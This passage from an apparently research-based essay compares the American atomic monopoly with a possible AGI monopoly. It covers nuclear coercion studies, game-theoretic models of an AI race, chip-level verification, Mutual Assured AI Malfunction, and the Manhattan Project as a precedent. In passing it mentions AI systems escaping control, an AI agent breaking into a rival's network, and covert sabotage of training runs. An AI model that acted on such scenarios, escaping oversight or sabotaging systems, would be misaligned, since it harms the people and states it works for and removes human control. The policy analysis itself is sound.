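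The United States never had a good moment for such an attack. In 1947 the Soviet Union had no atomic weapons to retaliate with, but the United States had only 13 bombs by the official count. By 1950 it had 299 and more than 260 aircraft able to deliver them, but the Soviet Union had tested a bomb too. We therefore can't tell from this period whether Truman would have resisted the temptation if he'd had hundreds of bombs and a rival with none.

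### The Soviet bomb and the spies

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The month before, the CIA had named mid-1953 as the most likely date. Air samples revealed the test, but *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense* (Wolk 2000) recounts that Defense Secretary Louis Johnson preferred for a while to think there had been a laboratory accident.

Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first bomb, which closely followed the design of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, separately passed on secrets. Historians commonly estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. It could not have saved much more, because the Soviet Union still had to find uranium,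 build reactors and make its own plutonium.

Espionage brought the Soviet test forward by a year or two, which ended the American monopoly just before the period when it would have been most useful. American bomb production had only just taken off. If the Soviet test had come in 1951 instead of 1949, the United States would have had 438 bombs by the official count before it lost its monopoly, rather than 170.

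### Do nuclear weapons help countries get their way?

The monopoly years are a single case, so political scientists have looked for patterns across many crises. *Standoffs* (Sechser and Fuhrmann 2017) examines 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one country demanded that another change the existing situation and threatened force if it refused. Strategists call this compellence, as opposed to deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from acting. *Standoffs* counts a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the country making the threat did not have to use force.

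Threats by countries with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and threats by countries without them 32 per cent. Even when only the country making the threat had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 per cent. The difference between nuclear and non-nuclear countries was no longer statistically significant after controlling for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors. The data therefore show no advantage from having the bomb, but they also don't show that it makes threats less effective.

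Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this by pointing out that a country can't use a nuclear bomb to seize a disputed city, as it could with an army, because the bomb would destroy the city. The country could threaten to destroy something else instead, but carrying out the threat would turn much of the world against it. It would rarely want what it was demanding enough to accept that reaction, because it had already been living without it. In 1968, North Korea had no nuclear weapons but still refused when the United States demanded that it release the captured ship Pueblo.

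Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, reached a very different conclusion. He studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons and found that the side with more of them was more likely to win. He argues that superiority makes nuclear war less costly for the stronger side, so it can run a greater risk of one. In a simplified version of this argument, a country would lose *V* by backing down and *C* in a nuclear war. It will stand firm as long as the chance of war is below

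*V* / *C*

If two countries value the prize equally but war would harm one of them half as much, that country can accept twice the risk. By this logic the United States should have been strongest before 1949, when the Soviet Union could not drop an atomic bomb on it. But *C* includes all losses from war, and the possible loss of Western Europe was a large one.

The two studies disagree because they address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having the bomb helps a country change the status quo through threats. Kroenig asks whether having more bombs than a nuclear-armed opponent helps a country achieve its goals in a crisis, including preserving the status quo. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part II*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) object that Kroenig counts the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995 as an American victory, apparently because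 China did not attack, which they say was deterrence at best. Kroenig (2013) answers in *Part IV* of the same exchange that deterring a change to the status quo is often hard to distinguish from forcing one. For example, the American demand in 1962 that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba could be seen as an attempt either to restore the status quo or to change it.

Sechser and Fuhrmann also count successes differently from Kroenig. They note that the side with more weapons won only 10 of his 20 crises, no better than a coin toss. Kroenig replies that in many crises nobody wins, so the right comparison is with the weaker side. Countries with more weapons achieved their goals 53 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for countries with fewer. This large gap rests on only 20 crises, which Kroenig divides into 52 pairings of opponents. Higgins et al. reanalysed his data in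 *Survivability Not Superiority* and found that the result did not hold under other reasonable ways of coding and modelling the data.

Kroenig distrusts the other data set because in some of its results countries with weaker conventional forces are more successful at making threats. This may be because strong countries ask for more. If a strong country demands 1,000 square kilometres, a weak one demands 200, and each gets its way a third of the time, their success rates are the same, but the strong country gains five times as much land. A country that can see it is outmatched may also give in before anyone threatens it, which leaves the most stubborn opponents in the data. Sechser and Fuhrmann tested for such selection effects in several ways, and their results barely changed.

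Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think both sides have studied the wrong thing. Most of the crises in both data sets involved no nuclear threat, so researchers may learn little from them about threats to use the bomb. Downes and Glaser find a nuclear threat in only six of the 50 cases in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data in which a nuclear-armed country made a demand. In the whole period since 1945, they find just ten nuclear threats meant to compel, three of which plausibly succeeded.

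None of this research directly tests what the American monopoly achieved against the Soviet Union. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data include no American threat from 1945 to 1949, and the first crisis Kroenig studies is the Korean War in 1950. Downes and Glaser treat the American position in the Berlin blockade as deterrence. Their only case from the monopoly years is Truman's warning to Japan after Hiroshima, when Japan was already losing the war.

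### Would an AGI monopoly be different?

An AGI could give its owner better ways to coerce other countries than the early bombs did. It might shut down a port or a payment system without killing many people, then restore it once the target gave in. With enough drones or robots, it might seize territory without destroying it. Sechser and Fuhrmann's two main reasons why nuclear threats fail would then apply much less.

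But usable force doesn't guarantee that threats will work. The United States could defeat Iraq in 1991, Serbia in 1999 and Afghanistan in 2001 without nuclear weapons, yet all three refused its demands and it went to war. Sechser and Fuhrmann count Iraq's refusal to leave Kuwait as a failed threat, even though the American-led coalition then drove the Iraqi army out. Their results are therefore evidence that a country with a monopoly may still have to fight to get what it demands, but they provide little evidence about whether it would win, which is what a decisive military advantage requires.

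AGI would also avoid the shortage that made the early monopoly so weak. The United States made only four bombs in 1947, while a company with enough chips could start thousands of copies of an AGI as soon as it had one. But factories would still have to make any physical weapons. If that took a year, the AGI's owner would spend that year roughly where the United States was in 1946, with a widely feared technology and few means of using it.

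The United States could not use the bomb to extend its monopoly unless it was willing to drop it. The bomb could not speed up American research, or slow Soviet research from a distance. AGI might do both, by helping to design its successor and by sabotaging a rival's computers. This is probably the strongest reason to expect an AGI monopoly to be more useful than the atomic one. Espionage could still end an AGI monopoly, and faster than it ended the American atomic monopoly if the thief already had enough chips.

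Hiroshima proved that the atomic bomb worked, but it might be harder to prove what an AGI could do. A country that demonstrated a cyberweapon would show its rival which flaws to fix, but if it kept the weapon secret, the rival might not believe it existed. Downes and Glaser expect a large nuclear advantage to help most when the threat comes as a surprise, because the target has not already taken it into account. If the same is true of AGI, a breakthrough that rivals had expected for years would give its owner less bargaining power than a sudden one.

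Political restraint may not carry over either. One president's refusal to start a nuclear war is weak evidence about what another leader would do with a weapon expected to disarm a rival and kill few people. But a country that won the race to AGI today would face a danger that Truman did not, because Russia and China already have nuclear weapons and could use them before the country's AGI had produced anything able to stop them.

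## How would rivals respond to a country that seemed about to win?

A country that fears a rival will gain a decisive advantage has most of its options before that happens. Afterwards it could only submit or fight a war it expected to lose. Until then it can race, steal the rival's models, sabotage or attack the project, or offer a deal.

A rival could save itself by delaying the leader's project rather than destroying it. If the leader is seven months ahead, roughly the gap between American and Chinese models today, sabotage that sets the project back seven months erases the lead.

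An attack becomes more tempting as the leader gets closer to success. Suppose a rival thinks that the leader will succeed with probability *s*, that an attack would stop it with probability *r*, and that the attack would start a major war with probability *e*. If living at the leader's mercy would be as bad as that war, and other costs are small, attacking makes sense when

*s* × *r* > *e*

Suppose a rival attacks only if the attack would reduce the leader's chance of success by more than the chance that it starts a war. If the leader has a 50 per cent chance of success, a cyberattack with a 20 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 2 per cent chance of starting a war easily passes this test (0.10 against 0.02). A missile strike with a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project and a 40 per cent chance of starting a war fails (0.30 against 0.40). But if the leader's chance of success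 rises to 90 per cent, the missile strike passes too (0.54 against 0.40). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a rival would probably start with hacking and might later turn to missiles.

Belief in a decisive advantage also changes what people in the leading country want to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises at RAND in which participants considered how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. Those who thought there was an advantage to getting AGI first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures.

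### The Manhattan Trap

In The Manhattan Trap, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the case for racing to superintelligence should oppose the race. They say the case depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first, a view known as defensive realism. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, a race brings dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power.

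A nuclear-armed rival would see a US AGI project as a threat to its existence. It might launch a limited attack with cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, hoping that the United States would not risk a full nuclear exchange in reply. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

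They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and reject them all. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they wouldn't be racing, so the United States wouldn't need to either. It might keep its progress secret, but the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety. Better security would stop rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

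They dismiss the first escape route too quickly, because a government might take superintelligence seriously enough to fund it generously but not enough to risk a nuclear war over it. Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will regard superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, which makes preventive war less likely. Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

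That reluctance might disappear if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again to prevent a decisive shift in power. They also worry about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. An AI race would raise the stakes in a dispute that could already lead to war.

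A country that avoided war could still lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman expect a race to move money and researchers away from safety, and methods that control one generation of AI might fail on a much more capable one. The least cautious competitor could also determine how fast the others move. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

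The last danger is that whoever controlled the superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's institutions as over foreign armies.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

Many people who accept all this still expect a race, because they think of it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had raced. In the tables below, higher numbers are better, and each cell gives the American result followed by the Chinese one.

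Prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does.

Trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The trust dilemma is also called a stag hunt, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* uses these numbers for it. The tables differ only in what a country gets if it races alone, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the trust dilemma. Mutual racing is a Nash equilibrium in both games, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only in the trust dilemma, because a country gets less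 there by racing alone.

Restraint still takes some confidence in the other side. If *p* is the chance that China holds back, the United States can expect a payoff of 3*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so it should hold back if *p* is above one half. Katzke and Futerman use more lopsided payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, the United States should hold back if *p* is above about 11 per cent. This is why they think even imperfect verification could support an agreement.

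In 2025, RAND researchers Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon found that the race to AGI could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country would fear that slowing down might give the other a decisive edge.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyzes a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each country sabotages the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the possibility of striking first, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. He finds conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to prevent proliferation only after he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI and systems that escape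 control.

It is surprising that repetition makes things worse, because it usually helps players cooperate by giving each a chance to punish the other for cheating. One possible explanation is that a decisive victory leaves nobody able to punish the winner. Suppose the countries play the prisoner's dilemma above again and again, and each values the next round at *δ* times the current one. If one cheats, it wins permanently with probability *h*, and otherwise both race for ever. Holding back then pays only if

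*δ*(1 − *h*) ≥ 1/3

If cheating has more than a two-thirds chance of bringing permanent victory, no amount of patience is enough to deter it. This game is much simpler than Root's, but it shows how a decisive advantage could undermine the usual remedy.

In both Root's last game and Katzke and Futerman's argument, cooperation is possible because the race itself is dangerous. The disagreement over which game is the right one is therefore largely about how dangerous racing would be.

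Whether a state prefers racing alone to mutual restraint depends on how much it values victory and how likely it is to avoid disaster. Suppose outright victory is worth 4, mutual restraint is worth 3, and a ruinous war or a runaway AI is worth 0. A state with an even chance of avoiding both disasters can expect 2 from racing alone, so it prefers mutual restraint, as in the trust dilemma. A state certain to avoid both can expect 4, so it prefers to race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The preference changes when the chance of avoiding disaster passes 75 per cent, or 30 per cent for a more ambitious government that values victory at 10.

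Better alignment therefore removes one of the main reasons for restraint, because a government that is sure it can control its superintelligence has less to fear from building it. War and concentrated power would still be dangers, but they might not deter such a government.

Katzke and Futerman assume that states want only security, but real governments may want more. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has said it seeks "global AI dominance". One ambitious state is enough to make the agreement fail, because if the United States would race whatever China did, China would have to race too, even if it wanted only security.

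### Could either side check?

A state can want mutual restraint and still race because it doubts that its rival will hold back. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is close to superintelligence and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it would lose control of it. It also thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds.

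To change that decision, an agreement would have to convince the United States that the chance of China building was below 10 per cent. If American leaders thought their own risk of losing control was only 1 per cent, the agreement would have to bring the chance of Chinese cheating below 1 per cent. A government that is more confident it can control its own AGI therefore needs more reliable inspections before it will agree not to build.

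An inspector who checks a base for a banned weapon may also learn what other weapons are there. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of this trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. In later work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that agreements are most likely to succeed when the military and civilian versions of a technology are easy to tell apart and neither the armed forces nor the economy depends on the technology.

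By this standard, Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on AI in general would probably fail but one on superintelligence could work. Satellites can detect huge data centres, and whistleblowers, auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks. Also, no country's economy would depend on superintelligence before it was built.

The weak point is the claim that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI development. A company may train chatbots in the same kind of data centre, and on the same chips, that it would use to build a far more powerful system. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

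Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose giving each AI chip a small additional processor that could prove what the chip had done and limit what it could do in future. Two countries that didn't trust each other could each supply one of these processors, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed. Each country could also build one layer of a nested tamper-proof casing.

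Inspectors would take some finished devices apart to look for secret changes. If they examined one in every thousand, and a cheat had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

or 63 per cent. With only 100 altered devices it would fall to about 10 per cent. This may be good enough to stop a country from secretly training a large model, which takes a great many chips. But Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to smuggle out a model that already exists. Countries would also have to track down the powerful chips made before the scheme began.

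### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

If states can't trust each other to hold back, they might threaten each other's projects instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state would not bid for dominance because it would expect its rivals to disable its AI project before it could finish.

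A rival could escalate in stages. It might start with espionage to learn what to target, then move to covert sabotage, such as having an insider tamper with the training data or a hacker quietly make the finished model worse. The next stage would be open cyberattacks on power stations or the chips' cooling systems, followed by missile strikes on data centres. The rival could also threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

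Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation, because AI projects are hard to protect. A country could bury its data centres, but that would take years longer and cost far more, and spies and hackers could still get in. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that governments explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities, and agree on how to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

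RAND's Michael Mazarr, one of the main critics, doubts in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a threat to attack a rival's AI projects is credible. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks are a more believable threat, but the target can repair the damage and fix the vulnerability.

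To respond in time, a rival has to know that a project is close to success. Satellites can show how many buildings a project has and how much heat they give off, but the decisive advance might be an algorithm, which satellites can't detect. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that intelligence agencies can infiltrate AI projects, and that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections.

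MAIM is most plausible if a country's AI advances fast enough to frighten a rival but slowly enough for the rival to act. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, suggests that China would probably have time to notice and respond if the jump to superintelligence took between months and years. An unexpected breakthrough in algorithms might catch China unawares, but IAPS would find that surprising because progress has been fairly steady so far. If the climb were very slow, China might never have a clear reason to strike.

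Mazarr sees no obvious threshold that would justify an attack. Even good intelligence would produce many false alarms if real bids for dominance were rare. Suppose that a rival makes such a bid in one year out of 20, that spies detect 90 per cent of real bids, and that they raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of the other years. Only about a third of the alarms would be real, so a state that attacked at every alarm would usually attack a harmless project.

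The inspections that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would reduce these errors. But a country that let inspectors into its most advanced laboratories would already have accepted much of what a verified agreement requires, and MAIM was supposed to make such an agreement unnecessary.

**Escalation.** Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a clear escalation ladder would keep each side from mistaking a limited attack for the start of a war. They consider missile strikes a last resort and probably unnecessary. Mazarr expects both sides to watch each other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. He also argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was stable because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither needed to strike first, whereas MAIM relies on states being ready to strike first to keep the peace.

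The threat of attack under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) might also make a country hurry if it thought it could build superintelligence before its rivals attacked, since it could then use the superintelligence to stop them. Yet even if MAIM is a poor way to keep the peace, it may describe how states would behave. A government that sees an easy chance to spoil a rival's training run may take it even if no doctrine calls for it.

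### Riding out the transition

Several RAND researchers want the United States to become harder to disarm or sabotage, so that neither side feels it must act at once. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the nuclear rivalry, in which a force that could "ride out" an attack could wait for confirmation before retaliating.

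They would make the American AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would not cripple its progress, and develop counters to new AI-enabled weapons as rivals produced them. Their priority is to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave American leaders as many choices as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes, the reverse of MAIM. Each would collect better intelligence on the other and on AI accidents. The United States would keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. It would also hide, disperse and defend its data centres, and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks and other emergencies.

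These measures would be useful even if nobody gained a decisive advantage. Another RAND paper argues that, as damaging AI incidents become more common, being able to cope with them could itself give a country a strategic advantage.

The strategy depends on having enough time, though. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with years between many discoveries and their practical use. If he is right, a country can patch its networks and disperse its missiles as each threat appears, but in that case a decisive advantage is unlikely anyway. If an intelligence explosion compressed the steps into a few months, some defences would arrive too late. Resilience would then help most if it were already in place, which is an argument for starting before anyone knows how fast AI will improve.

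Some of the precautions could also alarm a rival. China could not easily tell whether the United States was dispersing data centres to protect them or to conceal a bid for dominance, and investment meant to avoid falling behind looks much like racing. In her collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues instead that faster AGI development could make relations more stable by bringing clarity sooner. This might help if the two sides ended up roughly equal, but if winning the race gave a decisive advantage, clarity might come only when one side had won.

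### Are the two countries racing or talking?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, and warn that American talk of a race could provoke one. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Mazarr likewise says most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting a gradual contest in which the use of AI matters as much as how good the best model is.

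American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The talks resumed with more ambitious aims after President Donald Trump met Xi in September 2026. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the American government had announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

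An incident channel could be valuable in a crisis. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese network, Beijing could ask whether the American government had ordered the attack, and then decide how to respond. But the channel would not show either government whether the other was secretly building superintelligence. That would require the dialogue to produce some form of verification.

Joint work on safety might be easier to agree on. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Neither side wanted the other to lose control of its weapons, and the same should be true of superintelligence. The comparison is imperfect because these devices make a bomb safer without making it more powerful, whereas a method that makes an AI reliably obedient also makes it more useful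 to an army.

### What rivals' responses mean for who builds AGI

A secret state project would be the most provocative choice. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if the United States started a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, rivals would try to prevent their own lasting inferiority rather than accept it. Katzke and Futerman add that strict secrecy might drive away talented researchers, and that putting the project in one place would let an enemy destroy it with a single attack. A state could spread its project over many sites, but then more people would know about it and spies would have more ways in.

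If the work stayed with private companies, a rival would find it harder to pick out a target, because the same data centres might also serve hospitals, banks and millions of other users. An attack on them would look like an attack on the whole economy. That might deter the attacker, but the mix of uses would also make a real bid for dominance harder to distinguish from normal business. Frelinger and Mueller's plan to make the industry more resilient could fit this arrangement, with the government helping to protect the companies without necessarily running them. However, a rival might not see much difference between a company under military guard and a state laboratory.

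An allied project could combine the money, chips and researchers of several countries. Aschenbrenner wants democratic allies to hold the lead, and in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, he argues that only American leadership could realistically produce an agreement to stop superintelligence from spreading. Rendall and colleagues object that China would have to let the allies win first. The allies would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting their terms, or disarm it without unbearable losses. To the Chinese government, an alliance that excluded China would look much like an American project with more resources.

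An international project that included China would remove China's main reason to attack it. Proposals range from a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European particle physics laboratory, to a single international body with a monopoly on the most advanced research. The monopoly resembles the 1946 American plan for atomic energy and faces the same distrust. The host country could seize the data centre, or a member could copy the model and leave. Chips that need approval from more than one country to run might make this harder, but the members would have to build and trust them before the project could begin.

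The remaining possibility is that nobody builds superintelligence, at least for a time. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary moratorium would last, because armed forces want some of the capabilities that make AI dangerous. Private companies also do most AI development, so a government that agreed to a moratorium would have to be able to inspect its own AI companies and stop them from building superintelligence. It would therefore need much of the power over them that a state-led project requires.

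## Is the Manhattan Project a good guide to who will build AGI?

People who expect governments to take that much power over AI companies usually have in mind the Manhattan Project, the secret state programme that built the first atomic bombs in about three years. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicts that around 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington will ask whether they need "an AGI Manhattan Project". He expects the national security agencies to end up in charge of AI research and the largest data centres. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a forum post replying to him, finds his premises about AI believable but disputes that a state takeover follows from them.

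### How the bomb became a state project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible, and that he believed Germany was supporting research on it. Roosevelt received the letter in October and set up a committee within days. In February 1940 the committee made its first grant, $6,000 for materials for an experiment at Columbia University. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history from the US Department of Energy.

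The grants were small because nobody knew whether a bomb would work. In 1939, Enrico Fermi, one of the physicists behind the Columbia experiment, saw "little likelihood" of one. He was fairly sure a pile of uranium and graphite could produce power, but it would be far too big to use as a bomb. In May and July 1941, panels of the National Academy of Sciences reported to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who organised science for the war effort, but neither could promise a weapon soon.

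A British report changed Bush's mind in the summer of 1941. A committee codenamed MAUD had calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily, would make an enormous explosion. An existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and it might be ready in about two years. Bush took these findings to President Roosevelt in October, who told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to start production. An American panel broadly confirmed the British conclusions in November. Roosevelt sent back his approval in January 1942, six weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war.

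By May the scientists in charge still couldn't tell which of four methods of making bomb material was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. That meant building huge plants in secret, and Bush gave the job to the Army Corps of Engineers. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August, and in September it put Leslie Groves, the officer who had built the Pentagon, in command. Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants on 28 December 1942, more than three years after Einstein's letter but only two and a half years before the first test.

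Gosling concludes that no single decision created the Manhattan Project, because each step followed from earlier ones. A state AGI project might also begin gradually, with research contracts and security rules, and have no clear date on which the government took over.

The Army paid and gave the orders, but universities and companies did much of the work. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm from Boston, designed and built one of the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the Tennessee Eastman Corporation ran it. Groves had to talk the chemical company DuPont into making plutonium. Its managers thought mass production by 1945 was possible if everything went well, but unlikely. The government owned the plants and hired the companies to build and run them, but it did not nationalise any of the companies.

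Groves could also get things no company could have got by itself. When copper was too scarce for the magnets at Oak Ridge, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury.

The Manhattan Project's records show that 125,310 people worked on it at its peak in June 1944 (Wellerstein 2013, *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*). So many quit or lost their jobs that the contractors hired more than 600,000 people in all. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million worked on the bomb before the war ended. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed it, accounted for a couple of thousand at most.

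### From wartime project to legal monopoly

After the war, Congress argued about whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy, but both of the main bills kept it in government hands. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made it the only legal owner of any plant that could produce enough material for a bomb. The Commission also owned all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later. Companies could still run the plants under contract, and private researchers could obtain small amounts of material.

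This made the wartime monopoly permanent law. The National Academies' *The McMahon Act* notes that Congress significantly rewrote the Act in 1954. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* still had a section on government ownership of all "special nuclear material", the new name for the material in bombs. Private companies could not own that material until 1964.

An equivalent law for AI would make the state the only owner of every data centre large enough to train an AGI, and of the trained models. In 1946 Congress took little from anyone, because the government had paid for the plants and already owned them. Today Congress would be taking the main assets of some of the world's most valuable companies, which would expect compensation and could challenge the law in court.

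### What it cost, and what companies spend now

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). The original estimate, which covered spending only to 1944, was about $148 million. In its most expensive year, the project accounted for 1 per cent of federal spending and 0.4 per cent of GDP.

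The Congressional Research Service dates that peak to 1946, probably by mistake. Monthly figures from the official history, which a reader posted below Wellerstein's article, show spending of $939 million in 1944 and $281 million in 1946. American output was roughly $220 billion in 1944, so the 0.4 per cent fits that year.

Private companies now spend far more on computing than the Manhattan Project cost. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about 2.4 per cent of American GDP, six times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. After adjusting for inflation, it is about twenty times the cost of the whole project.

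Some of that money goes on warehouses or data centres abroad, and many of the new chips will run existing models for customers. But even if only a fifth of the money, $145 billion, went on developing better AI, that would still be a slightly larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project received at its peak.

In 1942 nobody except the government would have paid for an atomic bomb. A government that wants AGI today can let investors pay for most of the work, so cost is no longer much of a reason for state control. That could change if investors lost faith before anyone had built AGI. A government that still believed AGI would be decisive might then have to pay for the work itself or accept slower progress.

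### Where AI differs from the bomb

Before the Manhattan Project began, physicists had published the discovery of fission, and the scientists who understood it best were urging the government to act faster, so Groves did not have to take the knowledge from anyone. AI companies, by contrast, keep their most valuable knowledge private, in trained models, unpublished methods and the heads of highly paid employees. The government would have to buy their cooperation or compel it, and researchers who disliked the arrangement could resign.

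The bomb also had only one customer, the government. The Congressional Research Service treats this as a main reason why the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme are poor models for energy policy. From 1974 to 2008 the US government spent $118 billion in 2008 dollars on new energy technology, more than it spent on either the bomb or Apollo, but most people consider the results less impressive. The technology had to be clean, varied and cheap enough for private buyers, and those aims often conflicted. The government's Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which backed projects too risky for industry, closed in 1986, partly because energy prices had fallen.

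AI partly resembles both cases. The armed forces might want it as badly as they wanted the bomb, but hundreds of millions of people already use it. If a government took over the data centres, it would have to keep serving those users or cut them off, and either choice would take attention or money away from the race for AGI.

**Secrecy.** Many workers learned what they had been making when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project effectively unlimited funding, while most members of Congress knew nothing about it. Gosling thinks the secrecy helped Groves by letting him make decisions with little regard for normal politics. AI companies, by contrast, advertise their progress to win customers and investors. A government could hide new results, but it could hardly hide a takeover of OpenAI.

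The Manhattan Project's largest sites were at Oak Ridge, at Hanford in Washington state and at Los Alamos in New Mexico, remote places that the Army could fence off. AI data centres already stand in many states and countries. A state project could use them where they are, but it would have many more sites to guard.

Groves had a clear goal: he needed a bomb that would explode and that an aircraft could carry. He also had milestones. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power of half a watt. The test in New Mexico in July 1945 showed that a plutonium bomb would work.

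AGI has no equivalent test, and people already disagree about whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies. A government could find it just as hard to tell whether its own project had succeeded, or to decide when emergency powers should end. But governments sometimes start projects before they have proof that they will work. Groves told DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium plants the day before Fermi's experiment worked.

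### How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?

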